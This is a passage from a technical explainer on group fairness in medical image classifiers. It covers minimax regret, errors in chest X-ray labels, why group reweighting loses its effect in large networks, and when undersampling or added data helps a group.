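Training then minimises the largest regret instead of the largest loss. If the model class contains the best possible model, regret is the same as excess error. In the example, group A's regret is 0.10 and the other group's is 0.01, so the weight goes to group A.

Agarwal and Zhang use a small example to prove that the two objectives can lead to different predictions. One source always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the number produced.

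| Prediction | Loss, constant source | Loss, random source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.03** |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3, while minimising the largest loss selects 0.6, which is slightly better on the random source but much worse on the constant one.

Minimax regret can also lead to a questionable choice of model. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (0.50, 0.90) and (0.51, 0.40) on two groups. Their largest regrets are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects the second model. Switching to the third would more than halve the second group's loss and raise the first group's loss by only 0.01.

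The main practical difficulty is estimating each group's lowest achievable loss. Agarwal and Zhang do this by fitting a model to each group's training data. A large network can fit almost any training labels, so this estimate would be close to zero for every group, and minimax regret would become group DRO. Measuring the loss on new patients avoids this problem but can overestimate the lowest achievable loss for small groups. Suppose group B's irreducible error is 0.15, but a model trained only on group B reaches 0.25 because it has too few images. If the model being trained has an error of 0.26 on group B, its excess error would appear to be 0.01 instead of 0.11, and the method would neglect the group with more room for improvement.

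Estimating irreducible error directly is no easier, because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains, the best possible classifier is usually unavailable. Chen and colleagues tried three statistical methods on census data used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For men, one method gave an irreducible error between 0.10 and 0.19, and another gave one between 0.001 and 0.040. At least one of these ranges must be wrong, even though the data had only 105 features, far fewer than an X-ray has pixels. Comparing two models on the same group doesn't require this estimate, because the irreducible error is the same for both and cancels out.

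### How accurate are chest X-ray labels?

The labels in MIMIC-CXR come from the CheXpert labeller, a program that applies rules to the text of radiologists' reports. Zhang and colleagues selected 1,200 reports that the program had marked "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic group. A radiologist then read each report, without seeing the X-ray, and judged whether it described no abnormality.

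The automatic label was correct in only 64.1% of the reports. It was least accurate for patients aged 80 or over and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnic group, but with about 400 reports from each ethnic group, a difference of several percentage points could have failed to reach significance.

The models also had their lowest AUROC in the oldest group, so group DRO may have given extra weight to the group with the worst labels. This could be one reason it didn't help when Zhang and colleagues grouped patients by age. Label errors could also have harmed Just Train Twice, because it probably gives extra weight to some mislabelled images.

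The evidence for this explanation is limited. Old age can make reports harder to label and X-rays harder to interpret, so the two problems could occur together without one causing the other. The radiologist checked only reports marked "No Finding", so the study can't show how often the program missed a normal X-ray. Reading a report also can't reveal mistakes made by the radiologist who wrote it.

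"No Finding" is an especially error-prone label because one overlooked abnormality makes it wrong. For *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists reviewed 1,000 reports that a similar program had labelled. Only 70% of the "No Finding" labels were correct, compared with 100% of the pneumothorax labels. If pneumothorax labels are similarly accurate in MIMIC-CXR, label errors can't easily explain why group DRO also failed to help with pneumothorax.

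Language models make fewer mistakes but have a similar weakness. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, a model extracted about 99% of individual labels correctly from reports on arm and shoulder X-rays. But each report had 25 to 29 labels, and the model got all of them right in only 74% to 86% of reports.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that older patients' results don't depend mainly on their share of the data. A network fine-tuned to detect pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. That result is compatible with hard images, bad labels, or features that work equally well at every age.

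### Random and systematic label errors

Label errors are random within a group if every label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the image shows. Petersen and colleagues point out that a model can still learn the correct rule from such labels, although it may need more data. The same errors in the test set make the model look worse than it is. If a share $r$ of the test labels is flipped,

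$$\text{measured error} = r + (1-2r) \times \text{true error}$$

If 20% of the labels are flipped, a true error of 0.10 becomes a measured error of 0.26. Lowering the true error to 0.05 lowers the measured error only to 0.23, so a five-point gain looks like a three-point gain and is harder to detect.

In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (2025), Claucich, Hooker and colleagues simulated random errors by flipping 40% of the training labels for women in an artificial dataset. Training on 80% women and 20% men then led to a smaller accuracy gap between women and men than training on equal numbers of each. Averaging 20 networks raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3% and almost closed the remaining gap. The test labels must have been correct, since no model could score above 60% on women if 40% of their test labels were flipped at random.

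In this simulation, the difficulty was therefore largely variance, which more examples and averaging can reduce. Neither would help if the images lacked the necessary information. The researchers also trained networks to detect lung opacity in CheXpert and got the best results with 60% women, although the gap was already small with equal numbers of women and men. Averaging isn't a reliable way to reduce group differences, since *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* reports that it increased unfairness on face and medical images.

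Systematic labelling errors follow a pattern that a network can learn. Suppose a test set contains X-rays of 1,000 older patients, and the labeller marks 150 of them "No Finding" because it always overlooks one mild abnormality. One model also calls these 150 X-rays normal and makes 50 other mistakes. Its measured error is 5%, but its true error is 20%. A second model recognises the abnormality and makes the same 50 other mistakes, so its measured error is 20% and its true error is 5%. The worse model would therefore score better on the test. Group DRO would also give the group little extra weight, because a network that reproduces the wrong labels has a low loss.

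A rough calculation suggests that the errors in MIMIC-CXR's "No Finding" label are not random. If the 36% of "No Finding" labels that are wrong were on randomly chosen abnormal X-rays, even a network that ranked every normal X-ray above every abnormal one would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. Glocker and colleagues measured 0.85. Either the labeller mostly misses mild abnormalities, which look almost normal, or the network has learned some of the labeller's mistakes.

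#### Wrong labels can shift the threshold

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, tested how systematic label errors affect the recognition of dense breast tissue in mammograms from three manufacturers' machines. For one manufacturer at a time, they relabelled as non-dense 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories. They then set one threshold for all machines, at an overall false positive rate of 10% on validation data, and measured sensitivity against the original test labels.

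| Manufacturer with wrong labels (share of images) | Sensitivity, original labels | Wrong labels in training | Wrong labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic (89%) | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| GE (8%) | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Fujifilm (3%) | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |

Each sensitivity is for the manufacturer whose labels were wrong. Wrong training labels caused most of the drop in sensitivity for the two smaller groups, while wrong validation labels caused almost all of it for Hologic.

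The number of wrong labels explains the size of the Hologic effect. About 19% of all images labelled non-dense were really dense. A good network gives these images high scores, so they count as false positives. Keeping the false positive rate at 10% requires a threshold high enough to exclude about half of them, which also excludes about half of the correctly labelled dense images. Researchers who saw only the final sensitivity might retrain a network that needed only a different threshold.

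#### Wrong labels can widen a real gap

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied breast MRI scans with two outlines of each tumour, one by an expert and one by an automatic program. They trained a network on equal numbers of patients from three age groups. Its Dice score against the expert outlines was 0.040 lower for patients aged 40 or under than for the oldest group. The gap was 0.056 when the same network was scored against the automatic outlines. Training on the automatic outlines widened the gap, measured against the expert outlines, to 0.066.

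Giving each age group the same number of easy and hard cases left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.036. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.016, but comparisons between gaps are more precise because they use the same patients. Bad labels seem to have widened the gap, but a gap remained with expert labels, which suggests that younger patients' tumours are also harder to outline.

### Telling hard images from bad labels

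The most direct test is to have experts relabel a random sample of test images from every group, including images with negative labels. With about 350 images per group, researchers could estimate a label accuracy near 64% to within five percentage points, though comparing training methods could require many more. If group DRO outperformed balancing on the corrected labels but not on the original ones, errors in the original test labels were hiding the gain. If the two methods still tied, researchers could also correct the training labels and retrain models with both methods.

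Ideally, the new labels would come from better information, because several experts can make the same mistake. Petersen and colleagues cite work by Daneshjou and colleagues in which fine-tuning on biopsy-confirmed diagnoses strongly reduced the differences in performance across skin colours. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* describes a knee X-ray model by Pierson and colleagues that predicted patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' arthritis grades. This eliminated a racial disparity in the assessments that more readings using the same grading system might never have revealed.

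Checking labels against hospital records is easier but less conclusive. Zhang and colleagues compared "No Finding" scores with deaths in hospital and length of stay. Among patients with the same score, some age groups had long stays more often than others, but either wrong labels or differences in care could explain this.

Repeat readings can show where labels are unreliable. If two radiologists each make random, independent mistakes on 10% of images, they will disagree on 18%. More disagreement in one group could mean careless labelling or ambiguous images, and a more informative test such as a CT scan can help tell which. If the radiologists agree but the CT scan contradicts them, they share a systematic error. If they disagree and the CT scan gives a clear answer, the X-ray may lack the information, although a network might detect something people miss.

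Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, propose a way to audit labels without collecting new ones. They train a network on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and count the pixels where its confident predictions differ from the recorded outline. The direction of these differences indicates whether a group's outlines tend to be too large or too small. However, the network may be wrong, or may have learned the same bias as the labels. They also test a rule that treats the group with the lowest early training loss as having the cleanest labels, but warn that that group's images may be easier.

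Learning curves show whether more data would help. Chen and colleagues train models on increasing amounts of data and fit each group's error with the curve

$$\text{error}_g(n) = \alpha_g n^{-\beta_g} + \delta_g$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ describe how the error falls, and $\delta_g$ is the level at which it flattens. The table continues the example of groups A and B, assuming that four times as much data halves the excess error.

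| Training images per group | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 4,000 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 16,000 | 0.15 | 0.255 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Group A performs worst with 1,000 images and group B performs worst with 4,000, although neither group's images have become harder. Researchers who saw only the second row could not tell that group A had much more to gain.

The level at which a group's error curve flattens is difficult to estimate because the curve is still mostly falling at realistic sample sizes. This level also includes errors in the test labels and any bias that more data can't remove. If a larger network or corrected labels lower it, the original level was not the group's irreducible error.

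## Does reweighting change what a large network learns?

Even when a group has accurate labels and plenty of room to improve, giving it more weight may not change the final model. A large network can often fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, training then ends at almost the same model whatever the weights were. The result covers both fixed weights, as in balancing, and weights that change during training, as in group DRO.

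### An example with two training points

Suppose a model has three parameters, $\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3)$, and its output is the sum of each parameter times the matching input feature. One training example has features (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and the other has features (1, 1, 0) and target −1. A perfect fit requires $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = -1$, so $\theta_2 = -2$. The third parameter can have any value, because the third feature is 0 in both examples.

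With squared loss and weights $q_1$ and $q_2$, each step of gradient descent is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i q_i\,(\text{output}_i - \text{target}_i)\,x_i$$

Let the parameters start at zero and the learning rate $\eta$ be 1. With weights 0.9 and 0.1, the first step gives 0.9 × (1, 0, 0) − 0.1 × (1, 1, 0) = (0.8, −0.1, 0). The table continues the calculation for three choices of weights.

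| Weights | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | (0.80, −0.10, 0) | (0.91, −1.18, 0) | (1.00, −2.00, 0) | (1.00, −2.00, 0) |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.00, −0.50, 0) | (0.86, −1.77, 0) | (1.00, −2.00, 0) | (1.00, −2.00, 0) |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | (−0.80, −0.90, 0) | (0.20, −0.97, 0) | (0.99, −1.99, 0) | (1.00, −2.00, 0) |

Any other positive weights lead to the same solution if the learning rate is small enough. Every step adds multiples of the two feature vectors, so the third parameter stays at zero. The parameters stop changing only when both errors are zero, and (1, −2, 0) is the only point training can reach where that happens.

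The parameters (1, −2, 5) would fit the training examples equally well but give different outputs for new examples with a nonzero third feature. *Implicit bias* is the tendency of a training procedure to end at one particular perfect fit among many. Here, which fit it reaches depends on the starting point and the examples, but not on how the examples are weighted. For example, training from (0, 0, 5) would lead to (1, −2, 5).

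The weights do matter if training stops early. After 10 steps, the model in the first row outputs 0.91 and −0.27 for the two examples, while the one in the last row outputs 0.20 and −0.77. The weights also matter if no model can fit both examples, as with the shadow that meant different things in two groups. Discarding an example is different from giving it a small weight, because without the second example training would end at (1, 0, 0).

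### Linear models and very wide networks

Zhai and colleagues prove the same result for any linear model with squared loss if the examples' feature vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many features as examples. If the training loss goes to zero, the final model doesn't depend on the examples' weights. The loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight settles at a value above zero.

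Group DRO can meet this last condition because its weights change less and less as the group losses approach zero. Zhai and colleagues tested this by training a linear model on six images of handwritten digits. ERM, balancing and group DRO all reached the same parameters.

The extension to neural networks relies on layers so wide that each parameter changes very little during training, which makes the network's output almost a linear function of those changes. Zhai and colleagues prove that the outputs of a reweighted network and an ERM network with the same starting point differ by at most an amount proportional to $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the layer width. Making every layer 16 times as wide halves this bound.

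The proof requires fully connected layers, a smooth activation function, a particular random initialization, squared loss, a small learning rate and unlimited training time. The gradients of the network's output for the training examples must also be linearly independent at initialization. Networks for medical images usually have convolutional layers and activation functions that aren't smooth, and researchers usually train them with cross-entropy. The theorem is therefore only a guide to what might happen in these networks.

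### Why the weights fade in classification

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, because a network that classifies every training image correctly can always lower the loss by making its scores more extreme. The parameters therefore keep growing, and the direction in which they grow matters more than their size.

Suppose there is one positive image with feature $x = 1$ and one negative image with $x = -1$. The score is $ax + b$, and the model calls an image positive if its score is above zero. For correctly classified images with large scores, cross-entropy is close to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the score for a positive image and minus the score for a negative one. If the positive image has a weight of 9, the loss is

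$$9e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-(a-b)}$$

For a given $a$, the best $b$ is (ln 9)/2 = 1.10, which puts the decision boundary at $x = -1.10/a$. When $a$ is 2, the boundary is at −0.55, well away from the heavily weighted image. When $a$ is 100, it is at −0.011, almost exactly halfway between the images.

The *maximum-margin* boundary is the one that is as far as possible from the closest training examples. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that linear models approach this boundary for any fixed weights, if some linear boundary separates the two classes. Zhai and colleagues extend this to changing weights, assuming linearly independent features. They show that if the weights stay above a positive minimum and the training loss goes to zero, the parameters can only settle on the maximum-margin direction. The loss does go to zero, and the parameters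 do settle on that direction, if the weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small enough.

Convergence can be extremely slow. Xu and colleagues derive a bound on the remaining difference that shrinks in proportion to 1/log $t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. For neural networks, they prove only that the margin approaches the same value however the examples are weighted, and networks with equal margins can still make different predictions.

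### Weak regularisation

*L2 regularisation*, also called weight decay, penalises the squared size of the network's parameters. This stops the parameters from growing without limit and can keep the network from fitting every training image, so reweighting can affect the final model.

In the example with two training points, the penalty is $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ and the loss on each point is half the squared error. The table shows the outputs for the two points at the end of training.

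| Weights | Weak penalty ($\mu = 0.01$) | Strong penalty ($\mu = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.94 and −0.96 | 0.09 and −0.27 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.97 and −0.82 | 0.41 and 0.28 |

With the weak penalty, the predictions nearly match the targets of 1 and −1 under both example weightings, but with the strong penalty, shifting weight to the first example gives the second example's prediction the wrong sign.

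Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of this result for very wide networks trained with squared loss. If the average training loss falls below $\varepsilon$ despite the regularisation penalty, the reweighted network's outputs differ from those of an unregularised ERM network by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Cutting the training loss by a factor of 100 would therefore cut this bound by a factor of 10.

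For the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes), they have no result for wide networks without regularisation, because the growing parameters break the linear approximation. They show that a network trained with a regularisation penalty to a low enough loss agrees with a maximum-margin model on every new input that the maximum-margin model classifies confidently enough. The theorems don't give numerical values for the constants, so researchers can't use them to calculate how low the loss must be in practice.

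### What happens in ordinary networks?

The theory grew out of experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2018) in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, weighting the classes at ratios from 256:1 in favour of one to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number.

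Networks trained with different weights also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label to a test image, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points. The 82% figure is probably somewhat inflated, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Discarding images from one class also changed the predictions. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that weighting made no difference for deep networks on an imbalanced version of the same photographs.

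Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that reweighting can be less effective in larger networks (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*). They trained networks to predict hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where few blond people were men, and weighted the groups equally. In its worst group, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the training images and 25.6% of the test images. Larger networks fitted all the training images, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%.

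The proposed explanation is that a large network can use gender as a shortcut for most people and memorise the few exceptions, which requires less memorisation than learning a noisier but more general rule. Discarding images until the groups were equal in size removed most of the shortcut's advantage, and a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of only 15.1%. In simulations, larger networks reduced worst-group error when there was no shortcut, and increased it only when the majority was large enough and the shortcut informative enough.

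These results suggest that balancing groups by reweighting images can have different effects from balancing them by discarding images. The equivalence theorems cover training on all the images with positive weights, but not discarding some of them.

### Making the weights count

The original group DRO paper reported that the method needed strong regularisation or early stopping to help large networks. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping can help on some easy tasks, but point to benchmarks on real applications where these methods still failed to improve significantly on ERM. Their theorems assume that training continues until the loss is close to zero, so they can't explain those failures.

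Byrd and Lipton raise the more practical objection that if the weights only matter with regularisation, their effect depends on how strong the regularisation is, and there is no obvious way to choose that strength. Sagawa and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation lowered worst-group error in large networks but raised average error.

#### Losses with a different tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that reweighting has little effect because of the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. If the loss is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, multiplying it by 9 has the same effect as lowering $m$ by 2.2, which is negligible once $m$ is in the hundreds. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, such as $1/m$.

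In the example with one positive and one negative image, the loss for large scores would be

$$\frac{9}{a+b} + \frac{1}{a-b}$$

The best $b$ is now $a/2$, so the boundary is at $x = -0.5$ no matter how large $a$ becomes. That is three times as far from the heavily weighted image as from the other one.

Wang and colleagues prove that with such a loss, the final linear model depends on the weights. They analyse a problem in which one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other, but the two classes are equally common in the test set. With suitable data, weighting the smaller class by about $\tau^3$ brings the test error towards zero, while the maximum-margin model has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe. A 10:1 imbalance would require a weight of about 1,000 instead of the usual 10.

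They also trained neural networks on images of cats and dogs and on the celebrity photographs, continuing after the networks fitted every training image. The new loss raised accuracy on balanced test sets by up to 9 percentage points over weighted cross-entropy. Early stopping helped both losses but reduced this advantage. The new loss was then still significantly better on cats and dogs, but not on the celebrity photographs. Changing the loss may therefore help less if researchers already stop early.

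#### Margins that depend on the group

Other methods change the scores inside the loss. Adding a constant to one class's scores has the same effect as a weight, so its effect also fades as training continues. Dividing one class's scores by a constant has a lasting effect. If the loss uses $(a+b)/3$ for the positive image and $a-b$ for the negative one, training moves the boundary to −0.5, as it does with the slower-falling loss.

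Researchers can apply this to groups by requiring a wider margin for small ones. These methods still need careful tuning. Wang and colleagues tested a loss that combines both kinds of adjustment. Its accuracy on cats and dogs was 58.6% with settings from the published range and about 10 points higher after a wider search.

### Do medical imaging networks meet the conditions?

The chest X-ray benchmarks usually involved fine-tuning large networks on hundreds of thousands of images. These networks may have enough parameters to fit all the labels, but the theory applies only if they actually fit them.

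Under the linear theorem, pretraining alone doesn't make the example weights matter, because two models with the same starting point still converge, whatever that point is. But a good starting point can produce a useful model after a few epochs, long before the weights lose their effect. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments with a pretrained language model, predictions with extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, while researchers typically fine-tune that model for three or four. Fixed pretrained features also limit which labels a linear classifier can fit.

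As a form of early stopping, researchers often keep the version of a network that does best on validation data, even if training continues afterwards. This version may come from a stage when reweighting still has an effect. Fine-tuning only some of the parameters can also limit how closely the network fits the training data. *FairTune* (2023) optimises this kind of fine-tuning for fairness and reports the best average ranking on its fairness measures in a comparison on medical images. FairTune isn't a reweighting method, so its result shows only that the choice of fine-tuning method can affect group differences.

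Label errors can keep the training loss well above zero, so that reweighting still affects what the network learns. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random and the network learns the correct rule without memorising the errors, its cross-entropy on the training data is at least 0.50. The "No Finding" labels in MIMIC-CXR contain many errors, so a network whose training stops early probably still has a substantial loss. Long training can remove this effect. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, their networks memorised the errors and the importance weights still had little effect.

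*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) argues that high-capacity networks have much lower error on training images than on new ones, even when the training images are randomly altered. Differences between groups then come mainly from how well the network generalises, so a method that equalises training losses has little difference to reduce. But a training loss well below the test loss isn't necessarily close to zero, so the groups' training losses may still differ enough for such a method to matter.

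Two of the benchmark results also suggest that reweighting is not completely equivalent to ERM. Balancing sometimes beat ERM on chest X-rays, and group DRO performed worse than ERM for both groups on most of Tan and colleagues' datasets.

### A gain after hundreds of epochs

Papers on medical imaging rarely report how well a network fits each group's training images. Delzer and Bender (2026) report this for two microscopy datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained networks from scratch and then continued training them with group DRO.

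The first dataset, Camelyon17, contains images of healthy tissue and breast cancer metastases from two hospitals whose images have different colours. In the "symmetric" version, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images from the other. The "asymmetric" version had one rare combination of hospital and diagnosis. Each version had 800 training images, with 8 in each rare group. The second dataset, Follicles, shows ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and size can serve as a shortcut for telling the stages apart. It had about 1,200 training images, including 93 in the smallest group.

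| Worst-group accuracy | ERM, training images | ERM, test images | After group DRO, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 100% | 9.2% | 53.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 100% | 42.1% | 75.6% |
| Follicles | 49.4% | 48.1% | 66.7% |

On Camelyon17, the ERM networks classified every training image correctly, as the theory requires, but failed badly on new images from the rare groups. Group DRO brought large gains, usually after several hundred epochs. These gains seem to contradict the theory, since long training should make the weights matter less.

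Regularisation can explain this result. Delzer and Bender tried five strengths of weight decay and found that 0.1, an unusually high value, generally worked best. At their learning rate and momentum, weight decay alone would shrink the parameters by about 0.01% per step. If an epoch had 25 steps, halving the parameters would take nearly 280 epochs. The regularisation may therefore have needed the long training to undo the original fit. They also kept the version with the best validation result, a form of early stopping.

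Their version of group DRO breaks another condition of the equivalence theorems, which require every weight to stay above zero. It adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ training images, where $C$ is a setting they adjusted during training. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392. Even if both groups had zero loss, the small group's weight would keep growing and the large group's would shrink towards zero.

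On Follicles, however, the ERM network misclassified about half of the worst group's training images, so group DRO still had a large training loss to reduce. Last-layer retraining on balanced data barely changed the last layer in most of the study's datasets, because the networks already classified all the retraining images correctly and the loss was very low. On Follicles, they classified 81.6% of those images correctly beforehand, and retraining raised worst-group test accuracy to 70.8%.

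The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the group weights. Delzer and Bender selected the ERM networks by overall validation accuracy but the group DRO networks by average accuracy across groups. They also didn't report ERM with the same strong weight decay, number of epochs and selection rule. They started from only one network per dataset, and each rare group in Camelyon17 had only two validation images. The Camelyon17 test sets had 1,700 images per group, but Follicles had only about 150 in total, so the gain on Follicles is much less certain.

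These experiments also differ greatly from typical chest X-ray benchmarks. A network can easily memorise eight images, whereas the oldest age band in MIMIC-CXR has about 50,000. The strong link between hospital and diagnosis in Camelyon17 was artificial and was absent from the test sets, so Group DRO had much more to correct than it would on a random split of hospital data.

### Measuring whether the weights had faded

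Researchers could test the explanation on any of the benchmarks by measuring each group's loss on the unaugmented training images, both after every epoch and for the checkpoint they select. An average over all groups can hide a high loss in a small group.

Researchers could also compare the predictions of ERM and group DRO networks on new patients, training both from the same initialization. Two ERM networks trained with different random seeds would show how much disagreement to expect by chance. If the training loss is close to zero in every group and the two methods disagree no more than the two ERM networks, the group weights have probably lost their effect. If the loss is still high, or the two methods' predictions clearly differ, their equal worst-group error needs another explanation.

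Researchers could test whether reweighting tied with ERM because the group weights lost their effect during training. They could repeat the training with several group weights and strengths of weight decay, and evaluate ERM with the same settings and selection rule. If this explanation is right, models trained with different group weights will become more alike as training continues without regularisation, but will differ more with strong weight decay or early stopping. If the group weights clearly affect the model and worst-group error still doesn't improve, strengthening their effect won't solve the problem.

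## When does more data or more weight for a group help that group?

Group weights only change how much each existing image counts. Giving an older patient's X-ray ten times the weight, for example, adds no information about other older patients. Images from new patients do add information, and the theorems showing that reweighted networks end up matching ERM don't cover this case, because each added image changes what the network has to fit.

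### What weighting costs

Suppose researchers have one image from each of 900 younger and 100 older patients. As before, balancing multiplies the losses by about 0.56 for younger patients and 5 for older ones. Half of the average loss then comes from only 100 images, so it would change more if the researchers had drawn a different sample of patients. The *effective sample size* measures this loss of precision:

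$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or about 360. If the loss has the same variance in both groups, the weighted average is only as precise as a plain average over 360 images.

| Training set | Effective sample size | Distinct older patients |
|---|---|---|
| 900 younger and 100 older, all images weighted equally | 1,000 | 100 |
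| The same images, equal group weights | 360 | 100 |
| The same images, 88% of the weight on older patients | 129 | 100 |
| 100 younger and 100 older, after discarding 800 images | 200 | 100 |
| 500 younger and 500 older | 1,000 | 500 |

The 88% in the third row is the weight that group DRO reached after fifty pairs of draws in the earlier example.

Weighting makes the average less precise, but the average then describes the mix of patients the researchers care about. This is useful when no single model is best for every group. If one model is best for every group, changing the mix doesn't change which model is best, so weighting only reduces precision. That may be one reason why balancing gave a lower worst-group AUROC than ERM in all six of Zong and colleagues' comparisons on large chest X-ray collections.

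*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derives the group sizes and weights that most precisely estimate a given mixture of group losses. Each image's weight should be inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its group's losses. For an equal mixture of younger and older patients' losses, if losses vary equally in both groups, the best set of 1,000 patients has 500 from each, all weighted equally. If older patients' losses have twice the standard deviation, the best set has 333 younger and 667 older patients, with half as much weight on each older patient's image. A group with more variable losses therefore needs more patients but less weight on each image. The proof concerns the loss of a fixed model, so it is only a rough guide to training.

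Weights can still partly make up for a poor mix of data. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated two data sources and varied the first one's share from 10% to 90%. ERM's worst-case loss changed with that share, while group DRO's stayed stable.

### Why discarding images can work

Discarding images (*undersampling*) gives a smaller effective sample size than weighting them, 200 against 360, but in practice it often does about as well. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) compared published results on six datasets, none of them medical. Undersampling's worst-group accuracy was higher than that of the best other method on Waterbirds and at most about 3 points lower on three other datasets. The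 largest shortfall was on a text dataset, where undersampling reached 68.9% and the best method 78.0%.

To explain this, they study a classifier with a single input feature between 0 and 1 and assume only that the relevant probabilities change gradually with that feature. Each group makes up half of the test set. They then ask how quickly the excess error can fall in the hardest problem that fits these assumptions.

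Suppose first that the groups are the two classes, patients with and without the disease. The excess error of any method then falls no faster than $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples in the smaller class. At this rate, halving the excess error takes eight times as many of these examples, and adding examples from the larger class doesn't improve the rate. The classifier has to decide whether each feature value is more common in patients with the disease or without it. If the distribution for sick patients is uncertain, knowing the distribution for healthy patients exactly isn't enough to decide. An undersampling method that divides the feature into intervals and takes the majority label in each one achieves the same rate, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

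If the groups are kinds of patients instead, the result depends on how much their features overlap. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of feature values. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common. The overlap $\tau$ is one minus this distance. If the label depends on the feature in the same way in both groups, the lower limit on excess error is proportional to $N^{-1/3}$, where

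$$N = (2-\tau)\,n_{\min} + \tau\,n_{\text{maj}}$$

| Overlap | $N$ with 900 majority and 100 minority patients | After adding 800 majority patients | After adding 800 minority patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 280 | 360 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

If the two groups' values for the feature don't overlap, the feature reveals which group a patient belongs to. One model can then be best for both groups, as an earlier section explained, but it can learn how to classify minority patients only from minority patients. So even when the groups don't compete, the model can perform much worse on one of them because it has too little data from that group.

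The theorem describes how error changes with sample size, but the excess error it guarantees is tiny, about 0.04 percentage points with 100 examples in the smaller class. It also allows for problems in which nothing learned from one group carries over to the other. X-rays of men and women may hardly overlap as images, but a network that learns what a collapsed lung looks like in men could still recognise one in women.

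Chatterji and colleagues also tested the prediction on small photographs, starting with 2,500 of cats and 500 of dogs. Adding dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points, while adding cats helped little or not at all and sometimes lowered accuracy. Networks trained with group DRO showed a similar pattern. The groups in this test were the classes themselves, the case where majority examples help least according to the theory. Results could differ for groups defined by sex or age.

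### Learning from other groups

Rolf and colleagues allow for learning across groups by adding a term to the error curve that Chen and colleagues fitted:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\,n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

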